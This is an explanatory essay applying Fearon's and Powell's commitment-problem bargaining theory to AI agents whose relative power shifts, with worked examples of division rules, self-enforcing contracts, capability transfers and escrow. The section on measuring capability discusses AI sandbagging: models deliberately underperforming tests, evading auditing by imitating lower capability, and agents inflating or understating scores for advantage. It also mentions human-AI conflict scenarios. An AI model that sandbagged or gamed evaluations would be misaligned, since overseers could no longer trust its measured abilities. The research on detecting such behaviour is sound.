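# Proposed solutions to the commitment problem between AI agents whose relative power is changing

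## The commitment problem when one agent is growing stronger

In bargaining theory, a commitment problem arises when two parties would both do better under some agreement than in a fight, but cannot settle on it because at least one would later have reason to break it. Shifts in relative power are a standard source of such problems. An agent that will be much stronger next year can promise today to keep sharing fairly, but its partner knows it will be able to take more by then. The partner may therefore prefer to fight while its own chances are still good.

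Political scientists developed the theory to explain wars between states, and the standard account comes from James Fearon and Robert Powell. Little in it depends on the parties being states, and writers on AI have begun to apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. These agents may come to bargain with one another. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, gives examples of what they might bargain over, such as the allocation of computing power, legal settlements, or the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor system should behave.

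The rising agent, R, is the one whose relative power will grow, and the declining agent, D, is the other. D's power may be constant or even growing, as long as R's grows faster. A promise is credible if, when the time comes, keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead calls a commitment credible when the other actors believe that the promiser will follow through. Those beliefs can be mistaken, so the first, stricter definition is a better test of a remedy.

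### Why a better deal than fighting exists

Wars are costly, and the parties know this before they start, so it is puzzling that they do not agree to something like the result the war would have produced and avoid the cost. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with two people who have $100 to divide. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

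Each person's fighting value, the payoff an agent can secure by force instead of agreeing, is $30. The two fighting values add up to only $60 of the $100 total because fighting destroys the other $40. That $40 is the bargaining surplus, which the two can share if they don't fight.

Fearon argues that some deal would have given both sides more than they expected from war, so the common explanation for war, that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, is not enough. His argument assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes to gamble, and that the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the last assumption is unnecessary. Two parties who both want an object they cannot divide could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the destruction, but they have no way to hold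 the loser to the result.

### A worked example

Fearon's two bargainers divide one sum once. To model a shift of power, suppose instead that a resource yields 1 unit of value every round, forever, and that R and D decide each round how to share it. Both care somewhat less about later rounds, so each round of delay multiplies a unit's value by a discount factor, δ. With δ = 0.9, a unit that arrives next round is worth 0.9 today, and one that arrives the round after is worth 0.81. The total value of the resource, B, is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

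In any round either agent can fight. The winner takes the whole flow from then on, but conflict destroys a fraction d of it, here 10%. An agent that would win with probability p has the fighting value

M = p(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

R would win a fight with probability 0.3 now and 0.7 from the next round on. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 = 2.7 to R and 6.3 to D. These add up to 9, which leaves a surplus of 1. After R's rise, fighting is worth 6.3 to R and 2.7 to D.

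A permanent split of 35% for R and 65% for D would be worth 3.5 to R and 6.5 to D, so both would prefer it to fighting today. Both would also prefer any other permanent split that gave R between 27% and 37%. The second row of the table shows the problem.

| | R, keeping the 35/65 split | R, fighting | D, keeping the 35/65 split | D, fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.5 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
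| After R's rise | 3.5 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

From the next round on, R can nearly double its payoff by breaking the deal, and it would not have to fight to do so. D could then secure only 2.7 by force, so it would accept a demand that left it barely more than 27% of the yield. If no outside authority can enforce the original split, D has no reason to believe R will honor it.

### Powell's inefficiency condition

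R might try to keep the peace with a different offer, such as offering D very generous terms today. Powell calculates the most that R can credibly promise.

By fighting at date t, D secures M_D(t), so it will turn down any deal worth less than that. In the current round R can hand over at most the entire yield, which is 1. For later rounds its promises run into a limit. From date t+1 on, R can secure M_R(t+1) by force, so no promise that would leave R with less than this is credible. Out of the total value B, at most B − M_R(t+1) remains for D, and D discounts it by δ because it starts one round later. The most that R can credibly offer is therefore

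1 + δ[B − M_R(t+1)].

D fights if it can get more than this by force:

M_D(t) > 1 + δ[B − M_R(t+1)].

This round's yield plus the discounted value of everything after it is just the total value again, so 1 + δB = B. The inequality shortens to M_D(t) > B − δM_R(t+1). Swapping M_D(t) and δM_R(t+1) across it, and then subtracting M_R(t) from both sides, gives the condition in its usual form:

δM_R(t+1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].

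The left side is the shift in power, measured as the growth in R's fighting value from one round to the next, with the later value discounted. Conflict follows when this shift is larger than the bargaining surplus on the right side.

In the example, R can credibly offer at most 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.3) = 4.33. D can get 6.3 by fighting, so it fights. The shift in the condition is 0.9 × 6.3 − 2.7 = 2.97, which exceeds the surplus of 1. D would get 4.33 only if it collected the whole surplus after R's rise. In Fearon's version of the model, R makes all the demands and pushes D down to its fighting value, which would leave D with at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.43.

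Changing the numbers one at a time shows that the result depends on how far R's chance of winning rises, how much conflict destroys, and how fast the rise happens. R could still buy D off if its chance of winning rose only to 0.45, but not if it rose to 0.46. If conflict destroyed a quarter of the resource instead of a tenth, a deal would be just possible even with a rise to 0.7. If R's chance climbed from 0.3 to 0.7 in six equal steps, one per round, R could give D nearly all of the yield along the way, and D's payoff from peace could reach about 6.6, which is enough to buy D off.

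With four equal steps, D still does better by fighting at the start, even though no single step exceeds that round's surplus. This is because R can never hand over more than a round's whole yield, and the shortfalls add up. Conflict therefore follows whenever Powell's condition holds, but it can also occur when the condition fails.

The shortfall arises partly because R will be rich later but has too little to give now. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later survey chapter, notes that anything that lets the rising side transfer more would ease the problem, and mentions access to capital markets and foreign aid. In the example, R would need to find about 2 extra units today. A lender would have to consider whether a much stronger R would repay the loan.

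Fearon points out that D fights because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects R to attack it. D need not suspect R of greed or bad faith. Each side can understand the other's aims perfectly, and both can sincerely want to avoid the damage of a war. R's reason to break the deal comes from the situation it will be in later, whatever it intends today.

Fearon also notes that D has a matching commitment problem. If D could commit to fighting in the second round rather than accepting a smaller share, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have less reason to fight in the first. In the running example, this would not help enough. R could get 6.3 by fighting, so D would get at most 3.7 from then on even if it could not back down, and R's best credible offer today would still be 4.33.

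### Disagreement about who would win

In Fearon's second route to war between rational parties, each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Suppose R and D each believe they would win with probability 0.6. Each then values fighting at 5.4, and because the two values add up to 10.8, no division of 10 can satisfy both. An honest exchange of information would make a deal possible again. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or to hide plans that would lose their value if the other side learned of them, so neither can take the other's word.

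In the running example, R and D agree that the odds are 0.3 now and 0.7 later, and D fights because it knows this. Better information therefore cannot solve the commitment problem, and it could conceivably make matters worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay about states racing to build advanced AI, favours more transparency on the usual grounds that common knowledge of relative strength makes agreement easier. But it concedes that a state might become more alarmed if it learned more about a rival's progress.

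Powell gives commitment problems more weight than private information partly because about a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, while the two sides usually know each other's strength well after a few years of fighting. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited and that his emphasis is a research "bet", not a proven result. The two problems can also occur together, since uncertainty may start a fight and the inability to commit may keep it going. AI agents could easily face both, because it is hard to measure what an AI system can do.

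### Why AI might bring large and sudden shifts

Powell raises a doubt about his own mechanism in the later chapter. It requires a shift in power larger than the entire bargaining surplus, which seems implausibly large in many settings. A party that is losing power can usually offset part of the shift, for instance by moving spending from consumption to arms.

Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that AI could produce shifts of the required kind. He writes about conflict between humans and AIs, with the AIs as the rising side, rather than conflict between AI agents. The AIs he considers have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks the bargaining model stops being useful for vastly stronger AIs, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting.

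Goldstein gives three reasons. First, researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's accuracy improves predictably with each large increase in training data and computing power. More capable models are worth money, so developers have a motive to keep paying for those increases. Second, he cites experiments showing emergent capabilities, in which models that had been failing at a task suddenly began to succeed as training grew. Third, developers already use AI systems to improve AI systems, which could turn into recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

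The last two reasons matter most because they concern speed. When power shifts smoothly, the parties may be able to adjust the terms a little at a time, but a jump leaves no intermediate terms to adjust. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies, build up its own strength or reach an understanding with its rival.

Scaling laws and benchmark jumps describe performance on tests, whereas a power shift in the model is a change in the probability of winning a conflict. Goldstein says there is no obvious way to convert a test score into such a probability. A large benchmark jump might change the odds a great deal or hardly at all. His argument makes sudden power shifts a serious possibility, but it does not establish their size, which Powell's condition depends on.

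Scaling and self-improvement would presumably strengthen both AI agents, and if they strengthened both equally, the odds would not change. The odds shift when one agent gains strength before the other, for example by getting a large supply of new chips some months earlier. Fast growth magnifies the effect of such a lead. A six-month lead makes an agent about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

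Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, also treats humans as the declining side, but gives them a milder option than war. In his two-period model, humans can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period, and they do so if they expect the second-period deal to leave them worse off than halting would. Like a war, the halt can be a loss to both sides. If the AI could commit in the first period to a particular share in the second, no wasteful halt would occur.

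Mohseni adds two warnings about any device for binding the parties. It has to hold a party that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Its terms are also the result of a bargain, so they reflect the balance of power when the parties agree to them. He concludes that such devices are most likely to work if the parties set them up while the declining side still has leverage.

### Four remedies and three questions

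Rival states have mostly had no enforcer that they would trust with enough force to bind them. *Freeing Thucydides*, another forum post, argues that advanced AI systems might be able to supply one. It accepts that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but suggests that AI systems might inspect each other's weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), hold weights in joint custody, or train a successor together. Human governments have no close equivalent to these options. The post presents the idea as speculative.

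Proposals for AI agents fall into four groups. The first is a capability-indexed share, a rule agreed in advance that sets each side's portion according to measured future capability. R gets more as it grows, so it has less to gain from breaking the deal. The second is a capability transfer or escrow arrangement, in which R gives up some of its future strength or places assets with a third party that releases them only on stated conditions. Chadefaux (2011) argues in *Bargaining over power* that parties who can bargain over power itself need not fight over a shift in it. Third, agents that can read each other's source code could choose programs that visibly keep the deal as long as the other side's program does the same. Fourth, the two agents could hand their resources to a jointly designed successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, so that neither keeps the power to break the deal.

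Three questions apply to each of these remedies. The first is who gains from breaking the deal, and when. If the agents merely promise a 35/65 split, R gains at least 2.8 by breaking the promise from the second round on. A remedy can also give someone else a reason to break the deal. If R pays in advance, for example, D may be tempted to take the payment and fight anyway.

The second question is what stops the party that would gain from breaking the deal. It might face a penalty, forfeit something it has already handed over, or simply be unable to break the deal. The constraint must still work once R is stronger, because that is when R will want to break the deal.

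The third is what the other side must be able to check. Depending on the remedy, D may need to verify how capable R has become, who controls the assets in escrow, which program R is running, or what the successor will do once it has the resources. *Freeing Thucydides* admits that every means of verification itself needs verifying, but argues that the parties need only enough assurance to make the deal better than the alternative, not certainty.

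How confident D must be that R will keep the deal depends on how much better the deal is for D than fighting now. In the running example, D gets 6.5 from the 35/65 split if R keeps to it and 6.3 from fighting now. If R breaks the deal after its rise, D gets only 2.7. D will therefore hold off only if it thinks there is at least about a 94% chance that R will keep its word. Doubt about whether R will grow so strong would lower that figure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, comes to a similar view. If the rivals were very confident that the advantage was coming and that the United States would use it against them, credible reassurance looks difficult, though perhaps feasible with technical breakthroughs and considerable policy effort. If they were unsure, more modest measures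 might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

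## Division rules tied to future capability

A capability-indexed share builds R's growth into the original deal, much as landlords link rents to a price index so that neither side has to renegotiate when prices change.

The rule that sets the shares could take several forms. A power-following rule gives each agent roughly what it could get by force at the time. A capped rule keeps R's share below what R could get by force. A front-loaded rule gives D a large share in the early rounds in return for a small one later.

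### The three rules in the running example

In the running example, fighting is worth as much to R as a permanent 27% of the yield before R's rise and 63% after it. For D, fighting is worth 63% before R's rise and 27% after it.

A power-following rule could give R 27% of the first round's yield and 63% of every later one. R has no reason to fight after its rise, because fighting would get it the same 63%. But D gets only 0.73 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 4.06. Even if R gives up its first-round share, D gets 4.33, the most R can credibly offer. D fights now because it could get 6.3 by doing so.

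D would do about as well with no rule. If the two agents had no agreement and bargained after the rise, R would insist on at least 63% and D on at least 27%, so D would get between 27% and 37%. The index only fixes a division within that range in advance. D can't count on getting 37%, because it would accept as little as 27% rather than fight.

The flat 35/65 split is a capped rule in which R's share never grows. It suits D, but after the rise R would get 3.5 by keeping the deal and 6.3 by fighting, so R breaks it. A looser cap does not help. D needs 6.3 in total, and even if it takes the whole first round's yield, it needs another 5.3, or about 59% of each later round. That leaves R with at most 41%, when it could get 63% by force. With any cap between 41% and 63%, D would fight now, and if it did not, R would break the deal later.

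A front-loaded rule gives R its 63% from the second round on and is meant to compensate D for this in the first round. D's later share is worth 3.33 today, so D would need another 2.97 from the first round, which yields only 1.

| Rule | R's share in round one | R's share afterwards | D's total if R keeps the rule | What R gains by fighting after its rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-following | 27% | 63% | 4.06 | nothing |
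| Flat 35/65 | 35% | 35% | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Front-loaded | 0% | 63% | 4.33 | nothing |
| Loosest cap D would accept | 0% | 41% | 6.3 | about 2.2 |

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same limit on early payments in models of different kinds of conflict. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs a country and wants to stop the rich from launching a coup during an economic crisis. The majority can offer low taxes but cannot set them below zero, so a tax cut in one period is not enough, and the rich would also need to count on low taxes later. By then the crisis may be over and the threat of a coup gone, which would give the majority reason to raise taxes again, so the rich launch the coup during the crisis.

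Front-loading works better if R's chance rises slowly, for example in six equal steps, because R then has more early rounds to give away. Postponing a sudden jump does not help. If R's chance stayed at 0.3 for ten rounds and then jumped, D could collect its share for nine rounds and fight in the tenth, when it would face the same choice it now faces in the first.

### When the rise is uncertain

Indexing looks more useful when neither agent knows whether R will rise. Suppose R's chance of winning rises to 0.7 with probability q and otherwise stays at 0.3. No flat split can hold in both cases, because whichever agent ends up with the 0.7 chance of winning will insist on at least 63%.

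An indexed rule can give R 63% in the first case and 27% in the second. D then has 3.7 or 7.3 from the second round on. Adding the whole of the first round's yield, the most that R can credibly offer D is

1 + 0.9[3.7q + 7.3(1 − q)] = 7.57 − 3.24q.

R can offer at least 6.3, the least D will accept, as long as q, the chance of a rise, is no more than about 0.39. If q is 0.25, R can offer up to 6.76 and D accepts, but if q is 0.5, R can offer only 5.95 and D fights. Powell states his general condition in terms of the expected shift in power, so even a very large rise need not cause a fight if it is unlikely enough.

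D could get the same amounts by renegotiating in the second round if the talks went well for it. There is room for a deal here because R may not rise, not because of the index. The index spares the two agents a new dispute each time power changes. After the rise, for instance, any share for R between 63% and 73% is better for both than fighting, and each agent has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get more of that 10%. If power changed 20 times and each renegotiation had a 5% risk of ending in a fight, the chance of at least one fight would be about 64%. An agreed formula could remove much of that risk if both agents accept its readings and R does not press for more than the formula gives it.

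### Contracts that change only when they must

Economists have a well-developed theory of contracts that no court enforces. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) studied a firm and a worker who can each leave at any time and use an outside market where the wage moves at random. Both can gain from a steady wage because the worker dislikes fluctuating pay and the firm does not mind it. Under the best contract that neither would ever want to break, each market wage has a range of acceptable contract wages. The contract wage stays the same while it is within the current range, and otherwise moves just enough to return to it.

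*Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) argues for this roughly as follows. Suppose the contract cuts the worker's wage next period even though the firm would have stayed without the cut. The firm could instead pay a little less now and a little more later. Because the worker values steadier pay, this can leave the worker just as well off at a lower total cost to the firm, so the original contract was not the best available. Wages therefore fall only when the firm would otherwise leave, and rise only when the worker would. If no terms can keep both, the contract ends.

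R and D could use a rule of this kind, starting with a 35% share for R. If R's chance of winning rose from 0.3 to 0.35, both would prefer any share for R between 31.5% and 41.5% to fighting, so the split would not change. If R's chance rose to 0.4 instead, that range would be 36% to 46%, and R's share would rise to 36%. D would get about 6.4 in total, slightly more than it would get by fighting at the start. If R's chance rose to 0.7, its share would have to rise to 63%. D would then get only 3.98 in total, so it would fight before the rule came into use.

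The resulting rule adjusts shares to follow power but ignores small changes. Steady income, one advantage of the wage contract, is no benefit here because R and D in the example have no preference for it. But the rule gives them fewer occasions to argue, and when R's share rises, D loses no more than necessary.

Such contracts hold because a party that breaks them loses something later. Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993) models two people whose incomes fluctuate in opposite directions. Whoever is rich in a given period gives some income to the other, but only if sharing now and in future is worth at least as much to them as keeping everything today and getting no help afterwards.

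In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each person receives either the whole income or nothing, with equal probability, and the utility of an income is its square root. With a discount factor of 0.5, equal sharing is worth 1.41 to the rich person and refusing to share is worth 1.5, so equal sharing breaks down. With a discount factor of 0.6, the values would be about 1.77 and 1.75, so equal sharing would hold. The published article, *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1996), concludes that full sharing is the best arrangement in the long run if people are patient enough.

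After its rise, R does better by breaking the 35/65 split, however patient it is, because keeping the split gives it 35% of every future yield and breaking it gives it 63%. In Kocherlakota's model, a rich person gives because he expects to be poor again and need help. R's rise is permanent, so it has no future help to lose.

Two AI agents who overtook each other every few months could still have reason to fight, because the winner of a fight in the running example keeps the resource for good. In Kocherlakota's case, someone who leaves the arrangement goes back to an income that still fluctuates. Suppose that in each round either agent is equally likely to be the one with a 0.7 chance of winning. The agent that is strong today could get 6.3 by fighting and at most 5.95 by waiting, so it would fight. Powell describes a model of separatist civil wars, also by Fearon, with the same logic. A government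 is briefly weak and would like to buy off the rebels, but they expect it to recover and withdraw its concessions, so they fight while it is weak.

### When the shares are a source of power

So far, R's strength has grown for reasons unrelated to the deal. But if the agents are dividing computing power, a larger share today may make an agent stronger tomorrow and so entitle it to a still larger share. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) analyses this problem for two states bargaining over territory. He finds that under fairly general conditions war does not occur, even though giving up land makes a state weaker and invites further demands.

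In his model, one state names a division of the territory each round and the other either accepts it or fights. Call the demanding state's share x, and its chance of winning p(x). The odds in any round depend on the land each side held in the round before, because new land takes time to turn into military strength. If the other state's cost of fighting is c, the demanding state asks for the x_t that solves

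[1 − p(x_{t−1})]/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − x_t) + δ{[1 − p(x_t)]/(1 − δ) − c}.

The left side is what the other state would get by fighting now. The right side is what it gets by keeping 1 − x_t of the land for a round, then facing the same choice with weaker odds. If p changes smoothly with x, some demand always makes the two sides equal. Because war is wasteful, the demanding state would rather make that demand than fight. The result also requires that the land can be divided as finely as needed and that neither state likes to gamble.

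When each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land, each demand is for an extra c(1 − δ)² of the territory. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a cost of fighting c equal to one round's income from the whole territory, this is 1%. If land did not affect military strength, the demanding state would take 10% at once and then stop. Because each concession weakens the other state, it will concede less at a time, but the demands continue. Starting from an even split, it loses everything after about 50 rounds. It accepts this because the income it collects along the way is worth as much to it as fighting at the start.

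Peaceful concessions can stop before one side is eliminated. The outcome depends on how strongly the odds of winning a war respond to a change in shares when the two sides are roughly equal. If they respond strongly, the side that starts ahead ends up with all or nearly all of the territory, but if they respond weakly, concessions stop at a stable division. For example, if a state with 60% of the land had only a 55% chance of winning, and costs were the same as before, the demanding state's share would settle at 70%.

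If a rule ties each agent's share of computing power to its capability, a larger share could make an agent stronger and so increase its share again. Such a rule could prevent conflict while the other agent gradually disappeared. Whether this would happen depends on how much a little extra computing power improves an agent's odds in a conflict, which nobody has measured. Dividing a resource that cannot easily be turned into strength would avoid this feedback, but the agents' relative power could still change through outside sources of growth.

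### Jumps and impatience

Fearon's peaceful result depends on small concessions having small effects. He imagines two states separated by a river, where each is easy to defend as long as it holds its own bank. If one state is stronger and demands more land, any concession must give it a foothold on the far side, from which it could conquer the rest. Both states would be better off if the stronger one could credibly promise to stop there. But it would have an incentive to use its new advantage, so the weaker state may prefer to fight rather than concede any land.

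In Fearon's version, any jump in the odds, however small, can cause a war if the states are patient enough. Powell traces this to the model's treatment of the loss from war as a fixed amount, which becomes negligible relative to future benefits as the states grow more patient. If a war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause one when the parties are very patient. In the running example, where conflict destroys a tenth of the resource, this threshold is about 11 percentage points. This makes Fearon's mechanism less of a worry for rivers and mountain passes, but a new AI capability could plausibly change the odds by that much. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of such a jump.

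Chadefaux also shows that war can return without a jump if the two sides value the future differently. In Fearon's model, the rising side is willing to give up a lot today because it expects to do well later. A rising side that cares little about later rounds will not make that trade.

A small example in Chadefaux's two-round version shows how a peaceful division can depend on whether the rising side values the future. The declining side has a 60% chance of winning now, the territory yields 1 per round, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If the declining side holds 70% of the land, its chance of winning next round will be 50%, and each percentage point of land above or below 70% raises or lowers that chance by two points. If both sides value the second round as much as the first, they can agree to give the declining side 68% in the first round. But if the rising side cares only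 about the first round, it will concede at most 65%. That would cut the declining side's chance of winning next round to 40% and give it a total of 1.10 from peace, less than the 1.15 it could get from war.

Chadefaux points out that discount rates are hard to observe, so this is difficult to test on states. The question may be practical for AI agents, because an agent that expects its developer to replace or retrain it in a few months might care little about what happens afterwards. If that agent is R, it would have little reason to make large concessions now, even if its successors would gain a great deal from the peace.

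### What the index would measure

All of these rules require a numerical measure of capability that both agents accept. The obvious candidates are the computing power each agent controls, its benchmark scores, and a forecast of who would win a conflict between them.

Computing power is probably the easiest to count, but it leaves out how well an agent uses it. If R found a training method twice as efficient, its strength could rise sharply without any change in the index. Test scores are closer to ability, but Goldstein stresses that AI capabilities are hard to measure, and a score still has to be converted into odds of winning a conflict. A power-following rule needs a forecast of the conflict itself. A good forecast would require knowing each agent's plans and weaknesses, the things rivals most want to hide.

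The running example shows roughly how accurate the index must be. If the rule splits the surplus evenly after R's rise, R gets 68% and D gets 32%. Each error of 0.01 in R's estimated chance of winning moves the shares by 0.9 percentage points, so an error of more than about 0.056 in either direction would leave one agent with less than it could get by fighting. There would be more room for error if conflict destroyed more.

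The agents also have reasons to distort the estimate, depending on the terms and timing of the deal. Under a power-following rule, an extra 0.1 on R's estimated chance of winning is worth 0.9 units to R, so R gains by inflating its results, perhaps by training specifically for the test, and D gains by inflating its own. Before the deal, R has reason to understate its results, because D will fight if it thinks a large rise in R's power is too likely. R would also want to score low if a high score triggered extra payments to D or limits on R's growth.

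An AI system sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could fail tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally on other tests. In most of this research, experimenters tell or train the model to underperform, but *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier evidence of models underperforming strategically on their own initiative.

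*Below-Chance Blindness* tests a method that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who cannot remember the answers to a two-choice test will get about half of them right by guessing. A score well below half suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. Such a model can score close to chance and appear not to know the answers.

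A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), examines this habit as a possible warning sign. It cautions that a sophisticated model could imitate both an honest score and an honest pattern of answers. It reports that models evaded accuracy-based detection in an adversarial auditing game, apparently the one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by convincingly imitating lower capability. Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise inside a model, but this requires access to its internal workings, which R may not want to give to a rival.

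Even moderate suspicion could undo a deal. Suppose R's test results suggest a 30% chance of a large rise, which D could accept. If D also thinks R might be hiding its ability and be certain to rise, D's overall estimate goes up. It passes the 39% limit once D puts the chance of concealment at about 13%.

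## Handing over capability, escrow and staged transfers

A division rule changes what R receives but not how strong R becomes. R could instead give up some of its strength. States do this when they pull troops back from a border or scrap warships. Chadefaux asks why a rising state would not always do this to reassure its rival before a war began.

### Bargaining over power itself

In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain in each of two periods over a territory, which both value, and a stock of military resources, which are useful only for winning wars. One state proposes how to divide the territory and the resources, and the other accepts or fights. The division of military resources in the first period sets each state's odds of winning a war in the second, and a small change in the division changes those odds only slightly.

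War never happens in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Chadefaux proves this by finding one offer that is always better for the proposer than war and that the other state will accept. The proposer leaves the military resources where they are and asks for a share of the territory equal to its present chance of winning. The other state accepts because, over the two periods, this is worth at least as much to it as fighting. The proposer gets at least what it could expect to win in a war and avoids the cost of one, so it never gains by making an offer that the other state would reject. Chadefaux's doctoral dissertation, *Negotiating Power* (2009), adds that the result holds for any bargaining procedure in which the parties can choose war.

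In the running example, R does not have to keep its chance of winning at the present 0.3. If that chance is p from the second round on, R can credibly offer D up to 1 + 0.9(10 − 9p). D needs 6.3, so R must commit to keeping p at or below about 0.456. At that limit D gets 6.3 and R gets 3.7, which is 1 more than the 2.7 R could get by fighting. For the flat 35/65 split to hold, R would have to keep p at or below about 0.389, because above that it could get more than 3.5 by force.

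The word "lasting" matters because, as Chadefaux recognises, a rising state might scrap some ships and still outgrow its rival later. R could hand over more each time it was about to grow, and would have reason to, since D would otherwise fight. But each handover has to come before the growth takes effect, because once R's chance of winning has reached 0.7, R has nothing to gain by reducing it.

### What R can hand over

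Computing power fits the model best. Only one agent can hold a given chip, and the agents can divide a large stock of chips finely. Giving a chip to D also changes the odds more than destroying it does. Suppose that each agent's chance of winning equals its share of all the chips, and that R is about to have 70 of them and D 30. To lower its chance to 0.456, R must either destroy about 45 chips or give D about 25.

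Chadefaux's peace result assumes that military resources have no other use, but chips also do useful work. When the same resource yields both benefits and power, a rising side that cares less about the future may be unwilling to make the necessary concession. Chadefaux suggests that China, for example, might not slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. In the running example, R gains at most 1 from peace, a tenth of the whole resource's value, so it would fight rather than accept a handover that reduced its output by more than 1.

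Model weights and training data are different because R can copy them. If R gives D a copy of its model, R still has the model. Sharing can still make the odds more even, since only relative strength counts, but D needs enough chips to run the model. R could promise to delete its copy, but D would find it very hard to confirm that no others existed. R also can't take the model back if D later breaks the deal.

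Know-how is harder still. Chadefaux accepts that a state usually cannot give up knowledge, experience or morale. He replies that these mostly make material resources more effective, so a state can offset them by giving up more material. He suggests that power might take the form

M^α × I^(1−α),

where M stands for material capabilities, I for immaterial ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A great deal then depends on α. If it is one half, an agent that doubles its know-how can stay at the same strength by giving up half of its chips. If it is one quarter, the agent has to give up seven-eighths of them. An agent whose methods improved quickly might soon have too few chips left to do its work.

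Some capabilities can't be divided. Chadefaux points out that a rising state may then have to choose between conceding too little and conceding so much that it becomes the side with reason to fear the future. In the running example, a deal requires R's later chance of winning to fall between about 0.10 and 0.456. Below 0.10, D could no longer credibly promise R enough to make peace better than fighting now. If R's chance would be 0.7 with a single model and 0.05 without it, neither keeping nor deleting the model would allow a deal. In his dissertation, Chadefaux doubted that such capabilities were common, since even a nuclear arsenal can shrink in number and power. But Fearon found that even a small jump in the odds can cause a war between patient states, and this applies to small indivisible pieces as well.

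R may also have other rivals. Chadefaux models a state that bargains with two neighbours in turn. Giving up strength to satisfy one neighbour also weakens the state against the other, so it may prefer a war with the first to a worse position against the second. The problem gets worse with more neighbours, but disappears if the state can reduce its power against one rival only, as when a country gives up long-range missiles that it would not need against its neighbours. An AI agent might do something similar by giving up its access to D's computer systems, whereas giving up chips would weaken it against every rival.

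### Sharing discoveries

One kind of deal is easier because R keeps what it shares. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race for a powerful technology whose development could harm both sides. The laggard agrees not to pursue that technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that have renounced nuclear weapons to use civilian nuclear technology.

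A pact to share discoveries can hold when a promise of money would not. If a laggard stays out of the race in return for regular payments, it falls further behind until it can no longer threaten to come back, and the leader then has no reason to go on paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, and this threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the prize is large, the pact holds only if the gap between them is moderate, because a laggard close behind would rather race and a leader far ahead does not need a deal. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

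The laggard still concedes the main prize, though, and the pact does not bind the leader after it has won. For D in the running example, shared discoveries would be enough only if they permanently kept R's chance of winning at or below 0.456. Sharing can also show each side how close its rival is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that this kind of information can lower or raise risk, because rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but may compete harder when they learn they are close.

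### Escrow as a bond

Escrow can leave R's strength intact but penalize R for using it against D. R deposits something valuable with a third party and loses the deposit if it breaks the deal.

Under the loosest cap that D would accept, R gains about 2.2 by breaking the deal after its power rises, so the bond must be worth at least that much. This is more than the whole resource yields in two rounds. Protecting the flat 35/65 split would require a bond of 2.8.

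*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals about AI. One difficulty is deciding when the third party should return the deposit. If it returns the deposit on a fixed date, the depositor can wait until then and attack. If it never returns the deposit and the depositor gets no use from it, the depositor loses nothing more by attacking. Patell and Guest therefore suggest an asset that the owner can use while someone else holds it. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. For R, such a bond would have to be worth about 0.22 a round, or 22% of the disputed resource's yield, and R would have to be unable to replace it cheaply.

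Their other suggestion is to return the deposit a fixed time after the depositor reaches an AI milestone, which would give the other side time to catch up or negotiate. In the running example D never catches up, so it would have to collect enough before the deposit was returned. That would take six rounds even if D received the whole yield every round, and the deposit would have to be larger than 2.2 to hold R to those terms.

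R may not own anything worth 2.2 while it is still weak. Under the 35/65 split it receives 0.35 a round, so it would have to save its entire share for more than six rounds, but D has to decide now whether to fight. Borrowing doesn't obviously help. If a lender puts up the bond and R breaks the deal, the lender bears the loss unless it can make R repay after R has become much stronger.

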